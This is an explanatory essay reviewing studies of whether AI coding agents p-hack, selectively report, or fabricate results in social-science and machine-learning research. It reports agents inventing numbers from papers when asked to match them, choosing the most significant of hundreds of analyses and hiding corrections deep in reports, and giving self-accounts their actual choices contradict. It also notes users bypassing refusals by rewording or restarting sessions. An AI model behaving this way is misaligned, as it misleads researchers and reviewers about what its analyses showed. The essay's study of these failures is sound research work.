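A researcher who wants a particular result can ask a coding agent to find it. Bertran and colleagues showed that agents running on 2025 models often complied, even when the prompt told them not to mention the search. In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex.

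Asher and colleagues chose four published studies that had found little or no effect. An honest analysis of such data gives a disappointing result, so a sycophantic agent has a reason to keep looking, and the published estimate shows roughly what it should have reported. They framed the research question in two ways and varied the pressure on the agent to find a significant result across four levels. They ran 640 sessions, ten for each combination of model, study, framing and pressure level.

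Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) note in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* that the agents refused to p-hack except in one condition, which presented specification search as a legitimate way of reporting uncertainty. Drawing on this experiment and one other, Miao and colleagues report that prompts that explicitly steered agents into a search inflated the estimates, while ordinary prompts and prompts that only suggested a direction shifted them modestly.

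The rewording probably works because honest researchers make nearly the same request. Suppose an agent runs 50 defensible specifications of a policy's effect on turnout, and the estimates range from -1 to 3 percentage points with a median of 0.4. A researcher who publishes the range and the median has done a robustness check, while one who publishes only the 3 has p-hacked, even though the agent ran the same code for both. Calling the 3 an upper estimate is misleading unless readers also get the lower end and the number of specifications.

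An agent that refused every request to run many specifications would refuse a lot of sound work. It would do better to run them all and insist that the user report every result, but it can't enforce this because the user can copy one line of the output into a paper and delete the rest.

### Some research designs leave less to search

Each of the four studies used a different research design, and a specification search can move the estimate further in some designs than in others. The table describes four common designs.

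| Research design | How it estimates an effect | What the analyst can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | Compares groups formed by chance | Outcomes, exclusions, subgroups |
| Regression discontinuity | Compares cases just above and just below a cut-off, such as candidates who narrowly won or lost | How close to the cut-off a case must be, and the shape of the curve on each side |
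| Difference-in-differences | Compares the change in places that adopted a policy with the change in places that didn't | Comparison places, time period, assumptions about trends |
| Regression with control variables | Compares people with and without the supposed cause, adjusting for other differences between them | Control variables, sample, form of the model |

A randomised experiment leaves the least room for p-hacking, at least when the outcome and sample are fixed. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so adding or dropping a control variable usually changes the estimate only a little, and less as the sample grows. Without randomisation, each set of control variables may give a different estimate, and more data will not make those estimates converge. Even with a million observations, an analyst could choose among several precise but contradictory estimates.

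But an experiment with twelve outcomes and ten subgroups still allows 120 comparisons. Randomisation protects each comparison against bias from other differences between the groups being compared, but it doesn't prevent an analyst from picking the best result.

### Pressing an agent to match a published result

A prompt can also push an agent towards a known answer without mentioning significance. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, tested this on 54 published papers. They removed identifying details from the code and data, then gave Claude Code (running Opus 4.6) and Codex (running GPT-5.3-Codex) 221 tasks, such as extracting a coefficient or reading a plot. For 211 tasks, running the supplied code gives the right answer. For the other ten, some necessary data or code is missing, so the right answer is that the result can't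 be reproduced from these materials.

The agents did the tasks three times under each of three conditions. In the first, they had only the code and data. In the second, they also had the paper. In the third, they had the paper and a prompt that told them to explore alternative defensible approaches and select the results closest to the published ones.

An honest user can also give this kind of instruction. Alizadeh and colleagues give the example of a principal investigator who tells an agent to make sure its reproduction agrees with the published findings. A journal might ask an agent to verify that results reproduce, though asking it to report what the code produces would be more neutral.

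| What the agent received | Claude Code, all tasks | Codex, all tasks | Claude Code, ten impossible tasks | Codex, ten impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 93.4% | 62.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Code, data and paper | 94.5% | 65.4% | 63.3% | 90% |
| Code, data, paper and confirmatory prompt | 94.1% | 74.1% | 70% | 60% |

Overall accuracy held steady or improved under the confirmatory prompt. On the impossible tasks, however, Alizadeh and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 100% to 70% for Claude Code and from 90% to 60% for Codex. When the agents went wrong, they used numbers from the paper to fill in results they couldn't compute.

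However, the two falls are measured from different baselines. Claude Code's 100% comes from the runs without the paper, and Codex's 90% comes from the runs with it. If both are measured from the runs with the paper, Claude Code rose slightly, from 63.3% to 70%, and only Codex got worse. Access to the published answer was enough to mislead Claude Code, and the instruction to match it did no further harm. Codex mostly did well with the paper alone but got worse when the prompt asked for agreement.

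Each agent ran ten tasks three times, giving 30 answers per condition. Claude Code went from 19 correct answers to 21, which could easily be luck. Codex fell from 27 to 18, a more convincing change, although repeated runs of the same task are not independent. The comparison between the agents is rough because Codex needed extra guidance to build a working script, so their instructions differed somewhat.

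The confirmatory prompt seems to have improved Codex's overall score only by getting it to answer more tasks. With the paper but no confirmatory prompt, Codex failed to produce an answer on 12.2% of tasks, usually because of problems such as missing software packages or file paths that worked only on the original author's computer. With the prompt, it failed on 0.5%. Its accuracy on the tasks it answered was 74.5% in both conditions.

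Alizadeh and colleagues think the pressure to reach a goal made Codex persist through errors. That may be right, but these tasks can't fully separate persistence from copying. When a paper's result reproduces, an agent that copies the number from the paper gets the same mark as one that repairs and runs the code. About three-quarters of Codex's additional answers were right. The share would probably be higher if Codex had copied them all, though it could have misread the papers.

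The same feature limits what the benchmark can show about p-hacking. Alizadeh and colleagues describe the danger with a hypothetical paper that reports an effect of 0.18 (p = 0.03), while its code produces 0.12 (p = 0.08). An agent under a confirmatory prompt might then change the control variables, the sample or the standard errors until it got 0.18. None of the 221 tasks is like this. Either the code already produces the published result, so the agent has no reason to search, or something essential is missing, so a search can't succeed. On the impossible tasks, agents fabricated results, which is worse than p-hacking but easier to catch, since the log contains no calculation behind the number.

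As *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) uses the terms, an analyst that can find the right answer but lets something else decide what to report would have intelligence without integrity. Codex's results show why one score can't measure both qualities. The confirmatory prompt raised its overall accuracy by almost nine percentage points but made it perform much worse on the ten tasks that required it to admit defeat. Anyone who looked only at the overall score would have concluded that the prompt was an improvement and might have adopted it.

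### Requests from people with something at stake

In both experiments, researchers wrote the requests. Daley and colleagues built an agent at Meta to help with A/B tests, and they describe what people asked of it in ordinary use. In an A/B test, a company shows different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. The people who run these tests want their version to win, much as academics want a publishable result.

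Meta's ABTest Agent retrieves results, checks them and looks for the causes of anomalies. People decide whether to launch the product. The language model chooses which procedures to run, but conventional code computes the numbers. The software blocks the agent's formal reports until every section is complete and every table and figure links to an output of that code.

These safeguards make it much harder for the agent to invent a number, but p-hacking is possible using only correct numbers. "In a number of sessions", the agent recommended p-hacking techniques such as removing readings from unfavourable days. One user asked whether a treatment was significant in any seven-day period. Another told the agent that the result would become significant if a certain date were removed, and asked for valid reasons for removing it. Daley and colleagues say such prompts occasionally succeeded.

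Even small requests of this kind raise the false-positive rate. Suppose an experiment runs for 14 days, the treatment has no effect, and each day contributes equal and independent information. The chance of a significant result in the treatment's favour is 2.5%, half the usual 5%, because the other half of false positives go against the treatment. Dropping the treatment's worst day raises the chance to about 6%, and dropping its worst two days raises it to about 12%. Searching for a good week is worse. In a four-week experiment with no effect, there is a 19% chance that at least one of the four separate weeks is significant in either direction, and the chance is higher if the experimenter can try all 22 seven-day periods.

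The request for valid reasons is harder to judge, because sometimes a date needs to be removed. When a user asked about an odd metric, the agent found within ten minutes that the platform had been counting it twice on days when experiment versions rotated. Daley and colleagues estimate that the investigation would otherwise have stayed open for a day. Excluding or correcting the double-counted days would be sound.

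If data problems are equally common on days with good and bad results, an experimenter who investigates only the bad days will remove unfavourable readings and keep equally faulty favourable ones. The final estimate is biased even though each exclusion is justified. An agent could avoid this by checking every day for the same fault, whatever the result, but the user asked about only one date.

Meta now reviews sessions after they end. The audit looks for users or the agent trying one metric or period after another until something is significant, dropping data once the results are known, or prolonging an experiment after seeing how it is going. People may still look at any data when debugging, but a launch decision should be based on the metrics, success criteria and duration fixed before the experiment began.

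Reading whole sessions makes sense because a search can consist of individually harmless requests. A user might ask for results by country, then by age group, then without the first weekend, and an agent would refuse none of these requests. But an audit of one session could miss a search that continues in the next session or on exported data. Exports make up 8% of requests to the agent, and most are presumably innocent.

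Daley and colleagues refer only to "a number of sessions" and don't report how many sessions the audit flagged or how many it missed, so this could happen in one session in ten or one in ten thousand. Their account is still good evidence that people make such requests when a real decision is at stake, and that an agent in regular use sometimes helps.

Attempts to stop p-hacking with instructions alone can fail because the agent may not load the instructions. The ABTest Agent has 97 "skills", packages of guidance that it loads when a request seems to call for them. If it doesn't load a skill, it doesn't follow the instructions inside, and no error message appears. A rule against excluding unfavourable days would have no effect in a session where the agent didn't load the skill containing it.

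### What a refusal is worth

Current agents can recognise flagrant misconduct. In a test from *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a supervisor asked Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, to change a recorded accuracy from 0.710 to 0.85 because the real figure disagreed with the hypothesis. The agent called this fabrication, left the file alone and wrote a note explaining why. P-hacking is harder to refuse because its individual steps, such as removing an outlier or adding a control variable, are often correct. They become misconduct only because of the analyst's reasons and what the report omits.

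Refusals are also hard to count. A second agent in that test also declined to alter the file, but the automatic check missed the refusal because it searched for a type of sentence the agent hadn't written. The opposite mistake seems just as possible with p-hacking, since an agent can object to the practice in its first paragraph and then carry out the search while calling it something else. To find out whether an agent p-hacked, researchers have to examine the code it ran and the estimate it reported, as well as what it said about them.

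Gunsilius and colleagues found a milder version of this in experiments that included newer models. Claude chose not to lead with the lowest of its roughly 30 p-values, explaining that this would have made the evidence seem stronger than it was. That is a good reason, but Claude had still looked about 30 times before choosing what to report. The researchers warn that their findings don't establish that Claude resists this kind of selection.

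The agent's disclosure of the 30 looks may be more useful to readers than its refusal to cherry-pick, because knowing the count lets them apply a Bonferroni cut-off of about 0.0017. They couldn't make that correction if they knew only about the refusal. However, readers of the published paper will see the count only if the user includes it.

A determined user can also open a new session after each refusal and try again. If an agent refused 95% of the time, this would take 20 attempts on average, most of them lasting seconds. A failure rate that low would be hard to rule out in an experiment. Asher and colleagues' design has 80 sessions for each model at each level of pressure. Even if an agent refused in all 80, its true refusal rate could plausibly be as low as 96%.

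Refusals do little to stop a researcher who has already decided to cheat, because the researcher can quickly reword the request or switch to a model that is less likely to refuse.

An agent's objections may be more helpful to people who don't realise they are asking for something wrong. A doctoral student whose supervisor says "see if you can get this significant" might pass the instruction on to an agent without much thought. An agent that objects, and says what an honest report would include, could prevent a false positive that nobody intended. This depends on the student using blunt language, though. Someone with more training might ask for "robustness across reasonable specifications", mean roughly the same thing, and get no warning.

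### Do the early-2026 results still hold?

Asher and colleagues' exact refusal rates and estimates from February 2026 probably don't apply to the newer versions of the agents they tested. A company can make its model more or less likely to refuse with each release. A model that gets better at following instructions might also comply more often with requests to p-hack.

Later work gives the broader pattern some support. When Alizadeh and colleagues told agents in their study of immigration attitudes to select results that supported a hypothesis, the estimates barely moved but Claude Code's verdicts changed. The refusal to falsify a result came from Opus 4.7, a later model than the one Asher and colleagues used. In Meta's November 2026 account, the company's agent still sometimes helped users exclude inconvenient days, but Daley and colleagues don't name the underlying model, so readers can't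 tell which generation it belongs to.

None of these later studies repeated the original experiment. Testing whether rewording still works on current models would require running the same four studies at the same levels of pressure. It would also require new wordings, because a developer could train a model to recognise the published prompt. An agent that refused that prompt but complied with a paraphrase would look safer than it was if only the published prompt were tested. Even an agent that refused both the old and new wordings might still favour significant results when nobody had asked it to, and refusing requests to p-hack would not prevent that.

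## Do agents favour significant results without being told to?

Giving agents data with no real effects is one way to test whether they favour significant results unasked. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 datasets from an imaginary trial of an employment-support programme. Each dataset had 2,000 participants at four sites, and half of those at each site were randomly assigned to the programme. The programme had no effect on any of the nine outcomes, which included employment, earnings, debt and psychological distress and were each measured 6 and 12 months later.

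The researchers told the agents to regress an outcome on the treatment but let them choose the outcome, the follow-up date, the sample and the exact regression. On behalf of a research team, they asked for a "compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study" and encouraged the agents to explore the data as they saw fit. They also asked them to explain their choice and discuss the finding's exploratory nature.

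An analyst who fixed the analysis beforehand would get a significant result in about 5 of the 100 datasets. The agents got one far more often. The last column of the table gives the number of independent tests, k, that would produce the same rate, using the formula 1 − 0.95ᵏ.

| Agent | Share of datasets with a significant finding | Equivalent number of independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 76 |
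| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 15 |

An agent that ran one regression for each of the 18 outcome measures and reported the smallest p-value would reach 60% at most. Luna, Sol and Sonnet must have gone further, for example by looking at subgroups or changing the control variables.

The false positives came from the choice of which analysis to report, not from faulty statistics. When the researchers took programs that Luna had written and ran them on thousands of new datasets with no effect, the programs gave a significant result 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, about as often as they should.

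Simulated data can look artificial, so Gunsilius and colleagues also tested Luna on data from three published economics experiments. These studied a workplace wellness programme, financial information for mothers, and ethical shopping. The researchers shuffled who was recorded as treated in the first two and made up a treatment for the third, so there was again no real effect to find. They also withheld the studies' preregistration plans, which would have shown the agent what to test. Luna reported a significant finding for 99 of the 102 datasets.

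In a further version of the simulated trial, the programme raised employment after 12 months by 6.2 percentage points, which also improved three related outcomes. Luna reported a significant finding every time, although in 12 of 99 datasets it picked an outcome that the programme didn't affect. Since it also found something significant in 98% of the datasets without an effect, a significant finding from Luna is almost no evidence that the programme worked.

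### What the agents said about their search

Most of the agents disclosed that they had searched. Sol, Sonnet and Opus corrected nearly all of their significant findings for multiple tests, and the median number of tests they counted ranged from 312 to 378 across the three. Luna corrected only 58% of its significant findings.

The agents rarely put the corrections in the part of the report that a busy user would read. Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents never returned the corrected p-value as their single finding. Depending on the agent, only 7% to 25% of the reports on significant findings gave the corrected value in their opening, and 31% to 85% opened without giving any concrete reason to doubt the result.

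An agent that discloses further down its report that it ran 350 tests has not hidden the search, but a user who copies only the first paragraph into a grant application will unintentionally leave it out.

The counts also suggest that Opus showed more restraint than its 54% implies. If it searched as widely in the datasets where it reported nothing significant, it probably saw significant results in nearly all of them and presented a different result as its main finding. But those searches may have been shorter, since the medians cover only runs that ended with a significant finding.

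An agent's account of its own motives can be wrong. In another experiment, Gunsilius and colleagues posed as a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank and told Luna they wanted to lead a policy brief with the most compelling finding on immigration and support for welfare. Luna ran the same regression on six survey questions about welfare. All six estimates were negative, and Luna chose the question about government responsibility for the unemployed, explaining that "it has the clearest negative estimate".

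Yet after its first regression, Luna had written that looking at the others was a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model". The researchers later reran the agent on parts of the data and found that it picked this analysis much more often when the result looked favourable. Luna may have meant what it wrote and still chosen the analysis based on its result, much as Simmons and colleagues described people doing.

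### Is asking for a "compelling" finding a request?

Gunsilius and colleagues describe their prompt as relatively mild pressure, but it does push the agent towards significant results. People seldom find a null result compelling, and a team that wants to motivate its next study presumably hopes for something promising. Asking for one finding also forces the agent to choose among hundreds of results, and the p-value is the most obvious way to rank them.

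On the other hand, nobody asked for significance, and the same sentence included a request for a finding that could be defended. "The programme had no detectable effect on any of 18 outcomes in a trial of 2,000 people" is easy to defend and could save the team from paying for a pointless follow-up. Opus reported a non-significant result 46% of the time, so the wording allowed this kind of answer.

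The prompt is best seen as a request for something interesting, and the agents mostly treated it as a request for something significant. Kucharski made a similar request for interesting patterns, and a manager who asks an analyst for "the headline" wants much the same thing, so the result applies to a common way of using agents.

The agent simulations don't give a false positive rate for agents in general. A user who names the outcome, the follow-up date and the regression leaves the agent little to choose. The simulations all used nearly the same prompt wording, so they can't show what would happen if the user simply asked whether the programme had worked.

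A more explicit prompt didn't always produce more selection. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents the data from a well-known 1994 study of minimum wages in fast-food restaurants and asked for the "most statistically compelling finding". This is the experiment in which Claude declined to lead with the smallest of about 30 p-values. The model was Sonnet, which had reported significance in 74% of the null trials. In this experiment, it was no more likely to choose an analysis when its result looked good.

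The mention of statistics may have made Sonnet more cautious. But Sonnet also had fewer choices with the minimum-wage data than in the imaginary trial, because the researchers had specified both the question and the method. It might also have been following the published analysis from memory, since it mentioned the original study in 18.7% of its logs, though disguising the data made almost no difference. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the wording.

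### Looking for traces in finished papers

Gunsilius and colleagues could recognise a false positive in their simulated trials because they had set every effect to zero. With real policy data, nobody knows the true effect, so researchers have to look for traces of p-hacking in the reported results.

Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation) has a large collection of such results from AI agents. David Yanagizawa-Drott launched it at the University of Zurich's Social Catalyst Lab to evaluate policies that nobody would otherwise study rigorously. Claude Code does most of the work, and other models write referee reports, according to Big Muddy's *An end-to-end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026). Gemini 3 Flash then compares the papers with published research from top economics journals, without being told which ones an AI wrote.

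The economist Scott Cunningham used Claude Code to collect all 651 papers that the project's agents had written, then sent them to OpenAI's models for analysis. He asks whether the agents p-hack in the title of his post about this, which Digital Humanities Now lists as *Claude Code 35*. But his main question was how AI agents think people expect the findings of a policy evaluation to be presented.

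Finished papers are weak evidence for or against p-hacking. The usual test uses the z-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error. A z-statistic of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05. If nobody selects results, values slightly above 1.96 should be about as common as values slightly below it. An excess just above the threshold, called bunching, suggests that someone nudged results across it.

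Published work by people provides a benchmark, but it depends on the method. *Methods Matter* counted test statistics between 1.76 and 2.16 in economics papers. Difference-in-differences studies had 25% more significant results than insignificant ones in that range. The excess was 18% for instrumental variables, a method that uses an outside influence on the supposed cause, and 3% for regression discontinuity. Randomised experiments had fewer significant results than insignificant ones. AI papers should therefore be compared with human papers that use the same method. Otherwise, an excess of significant results in AI papers might only reflect how many of those papers use difference-in-differences.

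Papers that economists have just submitted to a journal are also a fairer benchmark than published articles for AI manuscripts that no journal has screened. In *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias*, Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues found substantial bunching in such submissions before any editor had selected among them.

Even 651 papers may be too few to detect bunching just above the significance threshold. Suppose each contributes one main estimate and a tenth of these have test statistics between 1.76 and 2.16. If the agents' results bunched as much as those in human-written difference-in-differences studies, about 36 of the 65 would be significant and 29 would not. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance nearly half the time. Detecting such an excess reliably would take over 600 estimates in that range. Taking ten estimates from each paper could supply that many, but estimates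 from the same paper aren't independent.

Extracting the numbers introduces errors. A language model has to separate the coefficients that test a paper's main claim from those that belong to control variables or to placebo tests, which should come out null. Rounding can also distort the results. A coefficient of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01 gives a z-statistic of exactly 2, just past the significance threshold, but the ratio before rounding could have been anywhere from 1 to 5.

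A lack of bunching just below 0.05 doesn't show that the agents aren't p-hacking, either. A simulation on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, compares a literature produced by slow p-hacking with one produced by fast p-hacking. Slow p-hacking changes the p-value only a little at each step, so the first significant one tends to fall just under 0.05. With fast p-hacking, successive p-values differ by 33 percentage points on average, so the first significant one is as likely to be 0.01 as 0.049. Both kinds raise the false positive rate from 5% to about 30%, but only slow p-hacking makes p-values bunch just below 0.05.

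Agents can do either, depending on the options in the data. In the imaginary trial, an agent could switch from debt to distress to earnings, which is mostly fast p-hacking. If it reported the smallest of 300 p-values, that value would be far below 0.05. In the minimum-wage study, the options were more alike, such as counting all employees or only non-managers. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran Luna on about 3,000 random subsets of the restaurants in that study, its p-values bunched clearly just below 0.05.

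The researchers also traced some of the choices behind this. Luna picked each of four measures of employment at least twice as often when that measure gave the most significant result. The same was true of including or omitting controls for the restaurant chain, and for one of these options the ratio was 12.6. But Luna didn't follow significance alone. It used its usual measure 39% of the time even when another would have given a more significant result. The researchers had asked for the most statistically compelling finding, so these figures show how an agent selects results but are weaker evidence of whether it would do so unasked.

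Agents, unlike most human authors, often leave a record of the work they abandon. In a later post, *Claude Code 50*, Cunningham describes a file in which Claude Code keeps a diary of everything it did in a project, including the work it dropped. He considers the file valuable for understanding why agents behave as they do. A set of such files would show how many estimates an agent saw before it chose one, which finished papers can't show.

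### Agents that run machine-learning experiments

In machine learning, some systems select results because their developers built the selection in. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that can carry out a research project and write the paper without human help. They invented a task so that the systems couldn't have learned the answers in training. Each example is a sequence of coloured shapes that is accepted only if it meets a hidden rule, such as having exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

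Both systems run several experiments and use an internal reward to decide which to report. Luo and colleagues found that this reward had access to test set scores. It systematically favoured experiments that scored well on the test set, even when their training or validation results were weak, so the systems were selecting partly for luck.

Suppose ten methods each have a true accuracy of 70% and are tested on the same 1,000 questions. If their errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 72% on average. Readers of a paper could mistake that two-point gain for a modest improvement, but it would disappear on new questions.

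The systems did not cheat in every way available to them. Luo and colleagues tested whether they trained on the test data by flipping 20% or 30% of the labels at random. A method that has not seen the test data can then be expected to score no higher than 80% or 70%, respectively, so a higher score would suggest that the system had trained on it. Neither system scored above these limits. There was also no sign that the systems deliberately chose flattering metrics, although their choice sometimes depended on the order in which the task description listed the metrics.

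The systems did worse at choosing benchmarks. Luo and colleagues offered them 20 datasets of varying difficulty, told them only the best previous score on each, and asked them to pick four. The systems tended to pick either the datasets with high previous scores, which were the easier ones, or the first few on the list. They did not favour datasets on which their own methods did well, so this looks more like a crude habit than an attempt to improve their results. Both systems also occasionally made up their own data or used only part of what they had received, without disclosing it in their papers.

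Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, saw agents make nearly the opposite mistake. They gave two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished conference submissions, one each, and asked for papers worthy of a top conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original submissions reviewed the agents' papers and clearly rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

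The agents proposed hypotheses much like those of the human researchers, but rejected them after tests on small datasets, some synthetic or put together by hand. Their papers presented these negative results as substantive findings, although the tests were too weak to support them. If a test would detect a real effect only 30% of the time, failing to find one is weak evidence that there is none.

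Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They had a reason to look for something more impressive, because the researchers had told them to send their drafts to AI reviewers, and dozens of rounds of the agents' own reviews never produced an acceptance. But they mostly added caveats to the findings they had, rather than trying variants until one gave a positive result, and they finished with more than half of their model-usage budget unspent.

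The five recurring failures that Kirgis and colleagues list include poor judgement of what is publishable and drifting from instructions, but not p-hacking. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had a similar outcome. Three runs are too few to show that such agents rarely p-hack, but they show that agents told to produce a publishable paper don't always search for positive results.

### Why the findings differ

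The researchers' instructions are probably part of the explanation. The agents in the imaginary trial had to name one compelling finding, while Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents a research question that could be answered "no". An agent that considers a negative answer acceptable has less reason to keep searching.

The time and budget needed for another attempt also matter. A regression on 2,000 people takes a fraction of a second, so an agent can run 300 in one session. Experiments that train or test a model take longer and use up a budget. Agents that abandon an idea after one small experiment never build up a set of results to choose from.

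Newer models still seem to have this problem. The agents that found significance in the null trials ran on more recent models than those Kirgis and colleagues used. Within each company's pair, the stronger model reported significance less often, with Opus at 54% against 74% for Sonnet, and Sol at 88% against 98% for Luna. But Sol still reported it more often than Sonnet, the weaker Claude model, so capability isn't the only factor.

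A better model would also do little to prevent the selection that Luo and colleagues found, because that selection came from the harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and prompts. If the harness ranks experiments by their test scores, even a model that reports its results accurately will end up writing a paper about whichever experiment got the luckiest score. The usual safeguard, keeping the test set until the end, would fix this.

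A similar incentive could arise in Project APE. If the model that compares papers with top journal articles rates papers higher when their results are significant, anyone who uses its ratings to improve the agents will train or prompt them towards significance, even if no instruction mentions it. Researchers can easily test for this bias by showing the model pairs of papers that differ only in whether the main result is significant.

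The studies also differ in what they could detect. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for flaws in AI-generated research. It was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, about what chance would give, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. An investigation that relies on papers alone will therefore miss much of the selection.

Reading logs can also mislead. A reviewer who believed Luna's note about a "breadth check" would have concluded that it wasn't selecting by result. The GPT models also return only summaries of their reasoning, so the log omits some of their comparisons between results. The null trials avoid both problems because any rate of significant results well above 5% means that the agent selected by result, and nobody has to judge its motives.

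A null trial with several wordings of the prompt is still missing. One version could name the outcome and the regression, another could ask only whether the programme worked, and a third could ask for a compelling finding. If the rate of significant results stayed high under the second wording, the agent would be favouring significance without being told to. A rate near 5% would mean that most of the 54% to 98% came from the word "compelling" and the demand for a single finding, which users could fix by rewording the prompt.

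## Does knowing the hoped-for answer change what an agent concludes?

People often tell an agent what they expect to find, if only by describing the paper they hope to write. An honest analyst would run the same analysis regardless. Two experiments using the same survey data on immigration and support for welfare tested whether agents do. In one, agents with opposite beliefs tended to report opposite findings, but in the other, a stated belief had very little effect.

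### Do researchers' politics affect their estimates?

The human benchmark comes from the many-analysts study by Breznau and colleagues. Before the analysis began, members of the research teams said whether they wanted tougher or more relaxed immigration laws. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) compared those answers with 1,253 estimates from 71 of the teams.

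A negative estimate means that more immigration goes with less support for social policies. The average estimates were close, at 0.014 for pro-immigration teams, -0.008 for moderate teams and -0.019 for anti-immigration teams. The teams differed more at the extremes, where 11.9% of the anti-immigration teams' estimates were negative and significant in a one-tailed test, compared with 2.8% of the pro-immigration teams' estimates.

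When Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' disciplines, experience and size, the gap between the two camps grew from 0.033 to 0.085. Nearly all of the increase came from controlling for discipline, so the apparent influence of ideology depends heavily on that specification choice.

The original study concluded that researchers' characteristics explained little of the variation, but its regression also controlled for the methods each team chose. Borjas and Breznau argue that this hid the effect. Suppose anti-immigration teams get negative estimates because they prefer a particular measure of immigration. Comparing them only with other teams that used the same measure would make their politics look irrelevant. Five design choices accounted for about two-thirds of the gap.

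The finding that research teams' ideology influenced their results may not hold up. *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (Auspurg and Brüderl, 2026) reproduced the numbers but found a coding error that had effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams. These data points contradicted the ideology hypothesis, and restoring them made the effect statistically insignificant. This doesn't prove that politics had no influence, particularly as few teams were anti-immigration, but it makes the human result a weak basis for comparison with AI agents.

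### Agents with opposite beliefs

For each of four questions, Miao and colleagues wrote descriptions of two scientists with opposing beliefs. On immigration and welfare, and on coffee and health, the scientists disagreed about the direction of the effect. On social media and teenagers' mental health, and on gut bacteria and body weight, one believed in an effect and the other doubted it.

Twenty Claude Code agents took on each belief. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds, then picked one as its main finding. Every agent was instructed to analyse the data rigorously, and none was asked to p-hack or to reach a particular result.

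On immigration, the agents with anti-immigration beliefs tended to report negative effects and those with pro-immigration beliefs tended to report positive ones, with an average gap of 0.020. The agents' results also differed by belief on the other three questions. Miao and colleagues found similar gaps on immigration when they switched to Codex with GPT-5.4 and when they specified exactly which effect to estimate.

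The paper compares the agents' gap of 0.020 with a gap of 0.028 among 42 human teams, and concludes that the agents reproduced 72% of the human ideological gap. One problem with this comparison is that the paper classed a team as anti-immigration if its members strongly believed that immigration reduces support for welfare. A researcher can expect that and still want more immigration.

The two gaps may also be in different units. Miao and colleagues treat both as changes in the probability of supporting welfare for each extra percentage point of immigrants. Alizadeh and colleagues, who used the same human estimates, describe them as standardised, meaning measured in standard deviations. One human estimate was -0.35. As a change in probability, this would mean that three extra immigrants per hundred residents eliminated support for welfare entirely, so standard deviations seem more likely,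 in which case the 72% has no clear meaning.

The z-statistic has no units, so it avoids this problem. The gap in z-statistics was 5.7 between the agents and 0.6 between the human teams. The agents' beliefs therefore greatly affected how conclusive their results looked.

The most convincing evidence comes from a test on shuffled data, which doesn't depend on the human teams. Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey year, which removed any real relationship with welfare attitudes. Agents with opposing beliefs still reported effects that differed by 0.008 (p = 0.000001), 40% of the gap on the real data. This difference can only have come from the agents' choices.

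### How a belief gets into the analysis

In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap between their results widened over the next nine rounds, as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try. It widened again when they picked a main finding, because they tended to choose one that favored their belief more than their average result in the last round did. Both the search and the final choice contributed substantially to the gap on every question.

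The agents' notes show how this can happen even when no single step is improper. Two agents ran almost the same simple regression and got negative estimates. The agent with anti-immigration beliefs recorded this as a consistent pattern. The agent with pro-immigration beliefs wrote that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and decided to add country fixed effects, which remove stable differences between countries.

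That objection is reasonable, but looking for a problem only when the result is unwelcome is biased. Raising it wasn't a reliable way to get a positive result either, since among the thousands of models the agents fitted, those with country fixed effects were less likely than others to show a positive effect of immigration.

Other choices made a bigger difference. Models that measured immigration as a stock, the share of residents born abroad, mostly gave negative estimates. Models that used flows, or recent migration, were more likely to give positive ones. The odds of using a flow measure were 2.2 times as high for agents with pro-immigration beliefs as for those with anti-immigration beliefs. Human teams with pro-immigration beliefs also favoured flows, while anti-immigration teams favoured stocks.

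The similar first-round results suggest that the agents didn't know beforehand which methods would favour their side, and found out by running them. So a user who states a belief and asks for one regression probably has less reason to worry about bias than one who lets the agent keep refining its analysis.

### Would a reviewer notice?

Miao and colleagues had a different agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, check each main finding for serious methodological errors. It passed 137 of 160 analyses (86%), and all the gaps above come from those 137. People with PhD-level statistical training then reviewed 40 of the analyses without knowing that an AI had produced them. Each analysis had three reviewers, and at least two of the three passed 31 of the 40 (78%).

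The reviewers read a summary of the method that was about as detailed as a published paper's but left out the estimate. This kept their politics from affecting their judgement of the result. Borjas and Breznau describe an older experiment in which left-leaning psychologists rated a manuscript more highly when its conclusion favoured student activists.

The pass rates depend partly on the procedure. Before the review, another agent audited each analysis and repaired any faulty standard errors. Reviewers also had instructions to pass anything that a competent researcher could defend, and not to penalise weaknesses that any analysis of the same data would share.

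The reviewers also often disagreed about which analyses were flawed. On average, each reviewer passed 69% of them. If three reviewers each passed 69% at random, a majority would pass an analysis about 77% of the time, which is almost exactly the observed rate. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, or 70%. Chance would produce about the same agreement if the AI reviewer passed those 40 at its overall rate of 86%. Miao and colleagues describe the agreement as moderate, using a statistic meant for cases where most items pass.

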